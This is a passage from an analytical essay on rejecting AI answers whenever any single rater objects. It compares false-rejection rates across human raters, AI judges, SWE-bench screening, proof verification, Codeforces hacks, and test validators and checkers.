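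The comparison somewhat favors people because the rates are per critique and people made fewer comments. In the training data, the average human critique was less than half as long as a model's. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include a bad one, but also more likely to include the real bug. The models did catch substantially more of the bugs that contractors had planted. So people's lower rate doesn't establish that each of their objections was more reliable. The nitpick figures are also less certain, because raters agreed less about nitpicks than about whether a critique had caught a known bug.

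One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains both a sound objection and a poor one. The task was to write a function that opens a file only if it lies inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT's first objection, which was correct, was that a similarly named directory would pass this check. Its second was that the program opened files only for reading, though the task didn't require writing. The first objection is enough to fail the answer, but someone would have had to reject the second if it had been the only one.

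McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT claimed a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The objections were therefore useful, but about three-quarters of them weren't confirmed as serious errors. Many of those may have been correct but minor.

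In *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic mistakes in AI-written stories, ideas and advice, and explained each one. For instance, an Indonesian reader might object to a story that treats jasmine as a pleasant city smell, because the scent is associated with funerals. Another native speaker had to agree before the error entered the dataset. This is close to the reverse of a single-objection rule, since one dissenter can strike out a claimed error.

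Newer AI judges then searched for the confirmed errors. About 48% of the passages flagged by GPT-5.5 matched a confirmed error, as did 55% of those flagged by Claude Opus 4.7. The other flags weren't necessarily wrong, because the dataset deliberately leaves out debatable errors. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had originally spotted, so a reviewer who dismissed human objections whenever an AI judge found no error would often dismiss valid ones.

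### Do false claims become more common as models improve?

Unconfirmed claims probably make up a larger share of all claimed errors as models improve. In *Adversarial NLI*, people faced a better model in the third round than in the first. On Wikipedia passages, confirmed errors fell by 62% between those rounds, from 18.33% to 6.92% of examples, while unconfirmed claims per example fell by only 31%. As a result, the confirmed share of claims fell from 62% to 47%. It would have fallen to 38% if the rate of unconfirmed claims had stayed the same.

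Model quality wasn't the only thing that changed, however. After the first round, the researchers raised the limit on attempts per passage from five to ten, and a writer on a ninth attempt may well settle for a statement that only loosely fits its label. They also began switching at random between several models so that writers couldn't keep exploiting one weakness. Pay rose as the rounds got harder. The second round and the Wikipedia part of the third are a fairer comparison because they used the same kind of passage and the same limit on attempts. The confirmed share fell by less than two percentage points between those two, which could be chance.

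Verification may also have become harder. Once a model gets the easy cases right, the statements it still gets wrong tend to be subtle, and verifiers are more likely to disagree about a subtle statement even when the writer is right. Some of the fall in the confirmed share could therefore come from verifiers rejecting correct claims.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) comes closer to isolating the model's effect. Workers wrote statements for the same kind of task over 20 rounds, in three versions run side by side: one with no model to fool, one with a model that never changed, and one with a model that researchers kept updating. Workers fooled the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate, but fooled the updated one less and less. So improving the model makes real errors harder to find, even when the task stays the same.

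The share of statements discarded because people disagreed about the label was similar in all three versions, though slightly higher when there was a model to fool. This suggests that writers produce doubtful labels at a fairly steady rate, regardless of which model, if any, they are trying to fool. If so, a better model makes fewer real errors while the number of doubtful labels stays about the same. A better model may even turn more of those labels into claimed errors, because its correct answers will differ from the writers' wrong labels. However, the discard rate covers all statements, not just those that fooled a model, so what it implies about claimed errors is an inference.

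Raters' expectations of a model can also change how readily they object. Recchia and colleagues had clinicians review GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that the model got only about 20% right. The researchers told the clinicians this only after the first 149 questions. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before being told and 57.6% afterward. That clinician's agreement with the official answers rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. A second group of clinicians showed no significant change. The warning was accurate, so extra suspicion helped. Raters who know that a model is nearly always right may object less, which would reduce false claims but let more real errors through.

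## What happens when any objection decides and nobody checks it?

A rater who objects to only one correct answer in 20 is fairly careful. But under the single-objection rule, a correct answer is accepted only if no rater objects, so small individual error rates add up quickly.

### The arithmetic

Suppose n raters judge an answer independently. Let d be the detection rate, the probability that a rater notices the error in a flawed answer, and let f be the false-objection rate, the probability that a rater objects to a correct one. A flawed answer gets through only if all n raters miss the error, which happens with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The same reasoning applies to correct answers, so

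P(flawed answer rejected) = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

P(correct answer rejected) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose five raters each independently notice 20% of errors and object to 5% of correct answers. If one objection is enough to reject an answer, they reject 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67.2% of flawed answers and 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of correct ones. A majority vote would reject only 5.8% of flawed answers but almost no correct ones.

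The effect on the labels depends on how many answers are flawed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed. The rule rejects 67 of the flawed answers and 204 of the 900 correct ones, so only about 25% of its rejections are right. It produces more than twice as many wrong labels as approving all 1,000 answers unread.

Suppose someone checks each objection before it counts, and the check passes 90% of true objections and 10% of false ones. This effectively lowers d from 20% to 18% and f from 5% to 0.5%. The raters still reject 62.9% of flawed answers, but only 2.5% of correct ones, and about 74% of the rejections are right.

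| Rule, with five raters | Flawed answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Rejections that are right | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three must object (majority) | 5.8% | 0.1% | 85% | 95 |
| Two must object | 26.3% | 2.3% | 56% | 94 |
| One objection, unchecked | 67.2% | 22.6% | 25% | 236 |
| One objection, checked | 62.9% | 2.5% | 74% | 59 |

The last two columns assume that 10% of answers are flawed. The formulas also ignore false objections to flawed answers, which would reject a few more of them for a bad reason.

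Requiring a second objection instead of checking the first holds false rejections to about the same level, but it catches fewer than half as many flawed answers because it discards every error that only one rater noticed. Jain and colleagues tried a rule of this kind, which they call a minority veto, on AI-written feedback about student programs. They rejected feedback if at least four of their 14 models objected to it. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% by majority vote, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

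In this example, a check that keeps 90% of true objections only has to stop about 71% of false ones for the rule to do better than approving everything. But a check that kept only half of the true objections would cut detection to 41%. These calculations don't show how close human reviewers come to any of these figures.

Without a check, adding raters makes each rejection less reliable. About 31% of rejections are right with one rater, 25% with five and 15% with twenty. Going from five raters to ten catches another 22 of the 100 flawed answers and rejects another 158 correct ones. The first few raters find most of the easy errors, while nearly all the correct answers remain for later raters to reject by mistake.

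If models improve until only 1% of answers are flawed and rater accuracy doesn't change, about 3% of unchecked rejections will be correct, compared with about 20% of checked ones.

But the case against the unchecked rule depends heavily on f. The programmers Recchia and colleagues tested wrongly rejected about 1% of correct programs. Five raters with that error rate would together reject just under 5% of correct answers. If 10% of answers were flawed and d were still 20%, about 60% of their rejections would be right without any check. Those programmers had clear tasks and had to supply a failing test, so 1% is probably too low for ordinary rating work.

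### When raters make the same mistake

Real raters don't err independently. If the word "distinct" appeared only in a footnote to the task for Answer A, most raters would probably overlook it, and five identical objections would all have the same cause.

For a given f, shared mistakes reduce the number of correct answers that the unchecked rule rejects, because the false objections fall on the same answers. They also reduce the number of flawed answers it catches, because raters tend to miss the same errors. If five raters always agreed, the rule would give the same results as it would with one rater.

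For cases in between, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a beta-binomial model, in which some answers are more likely than others to draw a given verdict. Its correlation ρ runs from 0, for independent judges, to 1, for judges who always agree. With ρ = 0.2, the five raters in the example would reject 53.6% of flawed answers and 16.5% of correct ones. About 27% of their rejections would be right, compared with 25% under independence. So correlation makes the rule reject fewer answers of both kinds, but makes a rejection only slightly more likely to be right.

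Shared misreadings weaken the check more than independent mistakes do. Suppose 2.5% of correct answers belong to tasks whose wording misleads everyone, so that all five raters object and the reviewer agrees with them. Suppose also that the other false objections are independent, and that each rater's overall rate is still 5%. The unchecked rule then rejects 14.4% of correct answers. The check lowers this to 3.7%, compared with 2.5% when all mistakes were independent, and two-thirds of the remaining false rejections come from the misleading tasks. A second reviewer who reads those tasks the same way won't remove these rejections, and neither will counting objections, because all five raters object.

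There is weak evidence of this clustering among AI judges. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), panels of AI models voted on whether programs were correct. They wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, but only 7.5% otherwise. The gap could arise because certain correct programs mislead many judges at once, but close votes would contain more errors even if the judges were independent.

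### One flag removes a task: SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented use of the rule with human raters is OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench in 2024. Each task in this benchmark gives an AI system a code repository and a report of a real problem. The system's repair counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the problem.

Three developers rated each of 1,699 tasks from 0 (best) to 3 (worst) on how clear the description was and how fairly the tests would treat a valid repair. OpenAI removed a task if any one developer rated it 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* required developers to explain each rating in at least 100 characters and refer to specific files or lines where relevant. However, OpenAI describes no step at which anyone checked these explanations before removing a task.

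At least one developer flagged the description as unclear in 38.3% of tasks and the tests as unfair in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks because of these flags and other reported problems.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses the same ratings and reports how often all three developers flagged the same problem. They all called the description unclear for only 61 tasks (3.6%) and the tests inadequate for 321 (18.9%). In most cases, then, a task was removed even though at least one developer had seen no serious problem with it.

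That doesn't make the flags wrong, since the rule is meant to act on what others overlook. The flags also overlapped far more than chance would explain. If the developers had flagged tests independently, each at the same constant rate, all three would have flagged about 33 tasks rather than 321. Obvious flaws would produce this overlap, but so would tasks that mislead everyone, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

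Unanimous approval wasn't reliable either, and a single-objection rule can't catch a flaw that no developer reports. All three developers had accepted the tests for about 660 tasks. Two of the researchers reviewed these tasks and discarded 148, mostly because a test required an exact error message that the description didn't give. OpenAI's instructions had specifically warned developers to look for this problem.

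OpenAI itself later found many faults in the 500 tasks that it had kept and published as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They reported serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

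- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular implementation. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

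The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct repairs makes models fail, and OpenAI picked tasks on which a model had failed, so the sample was bound to contain an unusual number of bad tests. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16% of the 500 would be faulty. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the figure for the full set. They had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for tests that could reject a reasonable repair, and both models flagged 23% of the 500 tasks. (They flagged 35% of the public tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of which OpenAI's own audit had called broken.)

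Their validation data also allow a small comparison between requiring one objection and requiring two. Of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found to have unfair tests, at least one model objected to 94% and both objected to 89%. Of 94 tasks believed to be sound, at least one model objected to 18% and both to 4%. Requiring agreement therefore removed most of the apparent false objections and missed few additional unfair tests, a much better tradeoff than in the arithmetic above. The likely reason is that each model caught about nine in ten of the unfair tests on its own, whereas the raters in the example each caught one in five errors. Requiring a second objection misses more additional errors when they are subtle than when they are easy to see.

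The two models' mistakes were not independent. If they had been, the models' individual error rates imply that both would have flagged, on average, fewer than one of the 94 sound tasks. Both flagged the same four, which were Claude Opus 5.5's only mistakes.

SWE-bench grades repairs by a single-objection rule, with tests in place of raters, because one failing test is enough to mark a repair as wrong. When a test requires something the task never specified, failing that test is a false demonstration of error. To estimate how often this had happened, Aggarwal and Hu looked at the tasks that both models had flagged. They found 2,186 repairs by leading AI systems that passed the tests of existing behavior but failed tests written for the new fix. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements and ran the repairs again, and 61% passed.

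This is an upper limit on the false rejections, because a loosened test can also let a wrong repair through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed repairs passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and on four of those tasks, the repairs the researchers inspected had missed a related case. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so it may have partly repeated its own verdict. But even if only half of the newly passing repairs were correct, unchecked tests would have wrongly rejected hundreds of them.

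### Any reported error rejects a proof: pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues apply the rule to answers instead of tasks. In their method, pessimistic verification, an AI model checks a proof repeatedly. The most efficient version starts with the whole proof. If the model finds nothing wrong, it checks each half and then each quarter, always with the full proof for context, for a maximum of seven checks.

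GPT-5-mini checked 1,000 solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human graders had marked the solutions out of seven, and only a seven counted as correct. The model wrongly rejected 8.3% of the correct proofs with a single check and 15.0% with the repeated checks.

The balanced F1 score nevertheless rose from 0.768 to 0.833. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 66% to about 82%, as calculated from the published figures.

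Seven independent checks with the same error rates as the single check would have rejected about 45% of correct proofs and nearly all of the flawed ones. The actual rejection rates changed much less. The comparison is rough, because the later checks covered parts of a proof and many proofs didn't go through all seven. Still, it suggests that a model rechecking a proof tends to repeat its earlier judgment.

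Balanced F1 gives the two rates equal weight, however many proofs are actually flawed. If 10% were flawed, about 47% of the single check's rejections would be right at these rates, compared with 38% for the repeated checks. A developer who wants to catch as many flawed proofs as possible would still choose the repeated checks, but one who wants to use each rejection as a training label might prefer the single check.

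### Why existing labels can't count the false objections

All of these false-rejection rates assume that the human graders were right about which proofs were correct. But when Huang and colleagues reviewed objections to proofs with full marks, they found that many were sound. The results for all four models were:

| What the objection identified | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
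|---|---|---|---|---|
| A critical error that the graders had missed | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| A minor error that is easy to repair | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Nothing real (nonsense) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| All objections reviewed | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Eight of the ten objections from Gemini 3 Pro Preview exposed critical errors, but all 70 cases would count as false rejections under the graders' labels.

The graders gave seven out of seven to a proof that depended on the claim that, beyond some point, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. A perfect power is a whole number, such as 8 or 81, that is a square, a cube or a higher power of another whole number. GPT-5-mini's objection was that the proof used the length of an interval to limit how many whole numbers the interval could contain, although an interval shorter than 1 can still contain one. The objection is sound, and the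 claim is false. Every cube that isn't also a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 27 lies between 25 and 36, and there are infinitely many such cubes.

In another, less clear case, GPT-5 found a sign error that canceled out by the end of the proof, so the conclusion still held. The researchers thought the proof deserved five or six points. It was therefore flawed under the rule that only a seven counts as correct, but under a more lenient standard, rejecting it would be a mistake.

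If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, its real false-rejection rate was well below 15%, at about 3% if minor errors justify rejection and about 8% if they don't. The sample is small, though, and the researchers were judging objections that supported their own method. The same correction would change the Qwen model's rate very little.

Labels become less useful for counting false objections as raters get better at finding real flaws. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers labeled "correct" are really flawed, and that a good rater catches 16 of those and wrongly objects to ten of the other 980. Going by the labels, the rater made 26 false objections, but 16 of them were right. The single-objection rule exists to catch flaws like those 16, and a developer who screened out raters for disagreeing with the labels would remove the people who find them.

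Something similar may have happened with the four supposedly sound tasks that both of Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged. In each, the models pointed to a specific requirement the task had left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. The tasks counted as sound because three developers had approved them and nearly all leading AI systems had solved them. But a test can wrongly reject an unusual repair even if almost nobody writes one.

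Comparing verdicts with labels also misses false objections to flawed answers, because the verdict still matches the label. Huang and colleagues reviewed only the rejections that contradicted the graders, so they would not have found these cases. An accurate count requires reading the objections themselves, including those that led to the right label.

### Adding the missing check

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested a version of the rule that does check each objection. An AI model searches a proof for possible errors, then judges each one separately 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. One sufficiently confirmed error rejects the proof, regardless of the rest.

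The researchers compared this with voting, in which the model judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of correct proofs. With gpt-oss-120b, checking the objections increased the share of flawed proofs rejected from 38.4% to 70.4% on problems from the Putnam university competition, and from 35.9% to 58.0% on research-level problems.

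The Putnam comparison may overstate how well both methods work. The correct proofs were official solutions and the flawed ones came from AI models, so differences in writing style could have helped the methods tell them apart. The researchers also set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used to report results, so false rejections could exceed 5% on new proofs.

The check also had a weakness that more repetition couldn't fix. On the Putnam set, the method could not reject any flawed proofs without also rejecting a correct one, even at the strictest threshold, so the model must have kept confirming a false objection to some official solution. Further training on examples of serious and spurious errors largely solved the problem on this set, and the model then rejected 85.8% of flawed proofs without rejecting any correct ones.

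## How far can a program check a counterexample or failing test?

Nie, Ye and colleagues tested a check that relied on an AI model's judgment. On one set of proofs, the model kept confirming a false objection no matter how many times it repeated the check. When the demonstration is a failing test or a counterexample, ordinary software can do much of the checking instead. Software treats every rater alike, but its checks are only as good as the rules someone wrote for it.

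### Five checks, in order

Take the rater's objection to Answer B, which returns 7 for the list [3, 7, 7] when it should return 3.

| Check | Result for [3, 7, 7] against B | False demonstration it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the answer in a clean environment | B returns 7, as the rater reported | A failure that the rater misreported or that the rater's own test code caused |
| Validate the input | All integers, two distinct values, so the task allows it | An input that the task rules out, such as [5, 5] |
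| Run a reference solution on the same input | It returns 3 | A wrong expected result |
| Compare the two outputs | 7 is not a correct answer | A complaint about an answer that differs from the reference but is also correct |
| Repeat the run | B returns 7 every time | A failure that comes and goes |

The third check catches a rater who overlooked the word "distinct" and objects to Answer A, expecting 7. The REFUTE experiments showed that this check is unreliable if the objector also writes the reference solution.

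The environment must be set up correctly as well as clean, because a program can crash or run out of time under one set-up and not under another. Shi and colleagues therefore copied the Windows compilers and settings of the contest site their problems came from.

Requiring a test to fail repeatedly can hide real errors as well as remove false alarms. If a busy server makes a correct program time out in one run out of five, independently each time, the program will fail five runs in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so requiring five failures would remove nearly all such false alarms. But a program that relies on random numbers might really give a wrong result in one run out of five, and the same rule would usually miss that error. Running the reference solution equally often helps to tell the two cases apart, because a busy server should cause timeouts in both programs. The specification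 still has to state whether an occasional wrong result is acceptable.

### How Codeforces judges a challenge

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, has long used most of these checks on "hacks", the challenges that contestants make to one another's programs. Its founder, MikeMirzayanov, set out the formal rules in a post on the site.

During a contest, a contestant whose program passes a small set of initial tests can lock it, giving up the right to change it. The contestant can then read the programs that others in the same "room" of about 40 people have submitted for that problem, and challenge any that looks faulty by submitting an input on which it should fail.

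The system first validates the input. If the input breaks the problem's limits, the system notifies the challenger and ignores the attempt. Otherwise it runs the challenged program, and the hack succeeds if the program crashes, exceeds the time or memory limit, or prints a wrong answer. The expected result comes from the problem authors' solution, as a commenter explained under a later Codeforces announcement, so the challenger doesn't supply it.

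One successful hack takes away the program's points for that problem, however many other contestants read the program and found nothing wrong. This is a single-objection rule with human challengers, a required demonstration and an automatic validity check. Unlike raters, the challengers pick their own targets, and nobody asks them to approve the rest.

A successful hack earns 100 points, an unsuccessful one costs 50, and an ignored one costs nothing. A challenger who succeeds with probability p therefore gains

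100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

points on average, which is positive whenever p is above one-third. A guide by the user qwexd urges contestants to be absolutely sure before they try, but the scoring rewards attempts that will more often fail than succeed. The labels can survive this because a failed hack has no effect on the program it was aimed at. If a contestant who had overlooked "distinct" attacked Answer A with [3, 7, 7], A and the reference solution would both return 3. The contestant would lose 50 points and A would keep its verdict. An attack with [5, 5] would fail at the validator, at no cost to anyone.

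Some rounds also have an open hacking period after the contest. In a round that awoo (2026) announced for March 2026, contestants had 12 hours to challenge any program, and they could copy programs and test them on their own machines. In the original description of this format on Codeforces, inputs from successful hacks join the official tests, and the system then runs every complete solution against them. A sound counterexample may therefore expose the same flaw in many programs, but a bad input that gets past the checks can make the system reject correct programs the challenger never saw.

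### When the checks on Codeforces fail

In August 2023, a contest problem gave a list of numbers and asked how many pairs had sum x and product y. The problem statement ruled out x = 0, but one of the official tests included queries with x = 0. Some programs failed that test, and contestants complained under the announcement by Pa_sha (2023), who co-wrote the problem. Pa_sha later said the organizers had fixed the tests and rejudged the programs, and that the error had affected only a few people.

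Commenters on a post by I_am_Polish_Girl reported that the organizers had also canceled hacks that used x = 0. If so, the validator must have accepted those inputs, so it had the same gap as the official tests. One commenter looked at about 40 programs that had failed the bad test and found roughly six that failed only on the forbidden queries. The others also failed permitted queries. This informal count suggests that most of the rejections were deserved and a small minority were false.

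The reference solution can be wrong too. When Codeforces extended hacking beyond the end of contests, a commenter asked how the system would decide who was right if a challenger's input exposed a mistake in the problem authors' solution. The reply was that the system treats the authors' solutions as correct, but if they disagree with one another, it reports a failure and the authors have to investigate. Comparing several reference solutions can therefore send a case to a person for review instead of producing a false rejection, provided that the solutions don't all contain the same mistake.

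Another commenter pointed out that some programs that use random numbers would break if a challenger tried 1,000 random tests. If such a program fails on one test in 1,000, the challenger has about a 63% chance of breaking it within 1,000 attempts, but the program would probably pass if rerun on the input that broke it. Whether the original failure is a false demonstration depends on whether the task requires a program that never fails.

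### Validators that are too loose or too strict

A contest's authors can write its handful of validators by hand, but a collection of problems for training AI models needs thousands. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, had AI agents write them to repair the CodeContests collection. Only 67.1% of that collection's 1.18 million generated tests passed the new validators.

The original tests had produced many wrong labels. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million programs already labeled correct or incorrect, covering 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Each problem had about 100 tests on average, and a program was rejected if it failed any one of them. The two main causes of these false rejections were that some tests used disallowed inputs and that the collection recognized only one correct output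 for problems that have several.

Wang and colleagues then trained one model on the original collection and another on the best of the repaired problems. The second did slightly better on a separate programming benchmark, solving 81.2% of medium-difficulty problems compared with 78.6% for the first. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing disallowed inputs, because the researchers had also repaired other faults and dropped the weaker problems.

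An agent that writes a validator can understand the constraints and still make a coding mistake. To catch these mistakes, Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs printed in the problem statement, which should be legal. If the validator crashes or rejects a sample, the agent sees the error and tries again. This check can't reveal a constraint the agent overlooked, because legal samples satisfy that constraint too. Wang and colleagues had no automatic way to detect these omissions, and accepted that a small number of disallowed tests would get through.

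Some coding mistakes go undetected for the same reason. One example validator from Wang and colleagues is for a map-coloring problem in which no two countries may overlap. The agent's program tries to enforce this constraint by looking for a corner of one country strictly inside another, and for borders that cross. But two countries with identical borders have neither, so the program would accept a map with one country drawn exactly on top of another. No legal sample could reveal this mistake, because the program is wrong only about illegal maps.

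Shi and colleagues describe two further faults in validators from CodeContests+. One problem limited the number of friendships among party guests to 100,000, but its validator allowed every possible pair, about two million for 2,000 guests. A correct program fast enough for the stated limit could run out of time on such an input and be wrongly rejected.

The other validator was too strict. The problem involved memory blocks whose sizes were powers of two, starting with 2⁰ = 1, but the validator rejected any input that contained a block of size 1. If a rater noticed that a program mishandled exactly those blocks, the objection and its demonstration would both be correct, but the validator would reject the test and it would be recorded only as invalid. It helps if the validator explains its rejections. Wang and colleagues' validators report which constraint an input broke and, where possible,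 on which line, so a rater could check the rejection against the task.

### Comparing outputs when several are correct

According to Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces accept more than one output. A typical example is ordering a set of jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on. If there are ten jobs and none depends on another, all 10! orders (more than 3.6 million) are correct. A program that accepted only the reference solution's order would reject all but one of them.

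Such problems need a checker, a program that tests whether an output has the required property. For the job problem, it would confirm that no job in the submitted order comes before one it depends on. Even when a problem has a single answer, the checker has to allow for rounding if the answer is a decimal number and ignore extra spaces if spacing doesn't matter.

This doesn't always require a reference solution, since the checker can test the order of jobs using only the input. A reference solution is necessary when the task is to find the best possible result, because an order can be permissible without being the shortest.

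A checker can itself produce a false demonstration by rejecting a correct output. Wang and colleagues found that their agents' mistakes were concentrated in problems with several correct outputs, and that these mistakes more often meant rejecting a correct output than accepting a wrong one. Running the checker on the sample output from the problem statement catches some of these mistakes, but the sample is usually the most ordinary correct answer, and a strict checker is most likely to reject an unusual one.

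### Attacking the checks before using them

Shi and colleagues try to find these faults by having a language model attack its own validator. In each round, the model reads the constraints and the validator's code, then writes two inputs. One is an illegal input that the validator might accept, such as a list longer than the limit. The other is a legal but unusual input that it might reject, such as one containing the smallest permitted value. If either attack works, the model uses that case to rewrite the validator. The process stops after a set number of consecutive rounds in which both attacks fail.

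The model attacks the checker in the same way, with wrong outputs that look right and correct outputs that differ from the reference. A mistaken attack could make the checker worse, so the researchers keep the inputs very small, require the model to work out the correct output step by step, and have a second model review the result. In fewer than 5% of cases, human experts had to write or repair the validator or checker. Most were hard problems where the check is also difficult, such as when an input is legal only if a network contains a route that visits every point once.

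The tests in CodeContests+ had all passed the dataset's own validators. On a sample of 2,000 problems, 99.66% of the tests also passed the new validators that had survived the attacks. If the new validators are right, about one test in 300 was illegal in a way the old ones had missed.

For 1,000 problems that need a special checker, Shi and colleagues also measured how each improvement changed the verdicts on programs already labeled correct or wrong. Their figures translate as follows:

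| Tests and checks in use | False rejections | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as published | 4.66% | 17.82% |
| With the improved validator | 4.50% | 17.92% |
| With the improved checker as well | 3.38% | 15.96% |
| With new tests aimed at particular wrong programs | 3.62% | 3.95% |

The improved validator barely changed the results, probably because few illegal tests were left to remove. It would presumably matter much more for a collection like the original CodeContests. The improved checker removed about a quarter of the remaining false rejections. The new tests accounted for most of the drop in missed errors, which shows that good counterexamples can help a lot once the validator and checker are sound.

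Those new tests also raised false rejections by about a quarter of a percentage point. Shi and colleagues argue that the newly rejected programs had hidden bugs and were mislabeled as correct. This is plausible because every new test had to pass the validator and the standard solution had to handle it correctly, but the rates alone can't prove it.

Self-attack only partly closes the gap that Wang and colleagues left open. A model that left a constraint out of the validator may miss it again when it searches for illegal inputs. The second attempt could still catch the omission, and before Shi and colleagues published their benchmark, people reviewed every validator and checker that the process had changed. A rating scheme without that human review would have weaker protection.

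### Agreement among programs believed correct

A developer may have no official solution but many programs that passed earlier tests. The developer can then keep a rater's input only if, say, 95% of these programs give the same output for it, and use that output as the expected result. With 40 programs, at least 38 would have to agree.

Comparing what several programs do with the same input can catch some disallowed inputs even if nobody has written down the constraint those inputs break. On [5, 5], one program for finding the second-largest value might crash, another might return 5, and a third might return nothing. All three can be correct on allowed inputs, so their disagreement is a sign that something is wrong with [5, 5].

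The method also has several weaknesses:

- If a task has many correct outputs, correct programs will disagree on perfectly good inputs. The rule would then discard sound demonstrations unless a checker first established that the differing outputs were all correct.
- Programs can agree on a disallowed input. Most correct programs for the second-largest value would return 2.5 for [1, 2.5, 4], although the task allows only integers. A program that was written for integers and fails on 2.5 would be rejected falsely.
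- A subtle flaw may be present in some of the programs that earlier tests accepted. If three of the 40 have it, an input that exposes the flaw splits them 37 to 3. Agreement is then only 92.5%, and the rule throws away the very input that would have revealed the error.
- If nearly all the programs have the same flaw, the rule adopts their wrong output as the expected result. If 39 of the 40 programs overlooked "distinct", they would agree on 7 for [3, 7, 7], and Answer A would fail.

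The last two weaknesses bring back the problem with majority voting, so when there is a disagreement, it is better for someone to look at the input than to discard it.

### When no reference solution exists

Much real software has no separate program that computes the right answer, but an older version of the same software can sometimes serve instead. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*. They had AI models write tests for changes that engineers proposed to Meta's code, and looked for tests that passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Such a failure shows that the software's behavior has changed, provided that the test ran properly, but the engineers may have intended the new behavior.

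Between October and November 2025, engineers examined 600 of these failures by hand and described 14 patterns that point to a false alarm. Some patterns involved the test environment, such as a broken test runner or a web server that was down. Others involved faulty test code, especially "mocks", which replace other parts of the system during a test. In a third group, the test required something the software didn't have to do, such as run a function a certain number of times or put a set of entries in a particular order. The researchers don't report how common each pattern was.

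There was little evidence that automatic rules based on the patterns could pick out false alarms. Effective rules should have flagged more false alarms on changes that engineers accepted than on changes that engineers abandoned, reversed or sent back for revision. The published rates work out to about 54% of accepted changes and 53% of the others. A panel of AI judges did better, with about 77% and 62%. This is an indirect test, because accepted changes can contain bugs and engineers abandon changes for many reasons. Still, a rule can correctly detect that a test uses a suspicious technique without establishing that the failure is a false alarm.

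The AI judges also reduced the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. When they were most confident that a failure was a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. Becker and colleagues warn against reading much into that figure. Nearly all the failures were false alarms, so a program that dismissed every one of them would also have scored very high. They believe the judges discarded no real bugs, but they don't report measuring this, and the number of real bugs discarded matters more for a single-objection rule.

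For the most promising failures, the researchers contacted the engineers responsible. They first described the change in behavior in plain words, without sending the test, and asked whether it was expected. For instance, they might say that an expression used to be true and was now false. Of 41 such inquiries, eight led to confirmed bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers could dismiss the other inquiries within a few minutes.

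The engineers could answer quickly because they knew what they had meant the change to do. When a rater objects to an AI model's answer, there is often nobody like that to ask, so someone has to infer from the task's wording what a correct answer would have been.

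## Can a second reader tell a real flaw from a mistaken one?

When no program can settle an objection, a person or another AI model has to read it and decide whether it is right. This reviewer can be wrong, just as the rater can, but has an easier job because the rater has already pointed to where the answer supposedly fails.

### Why a stated flaw is easier to judge

Nie, Ye and colleagues found a good example while rechecking AI-written proofs that PhD-level experts had graded step by step. One problem concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The proof claimed that every cut must then run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips, and the graders had accepted this. A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, shows that the claim is false. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square,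 where only two of the three pieces have a corner, so the pieces meet the condition but aren't parallel strips.

Anyone can check this by hand without following the rest of the proof, but to find it, a grader would have had to doubt one plausible sentence among many. The researchers changed the labels of five of the 42 proofs graders had marked valid, and a human expert confirmed the changes.

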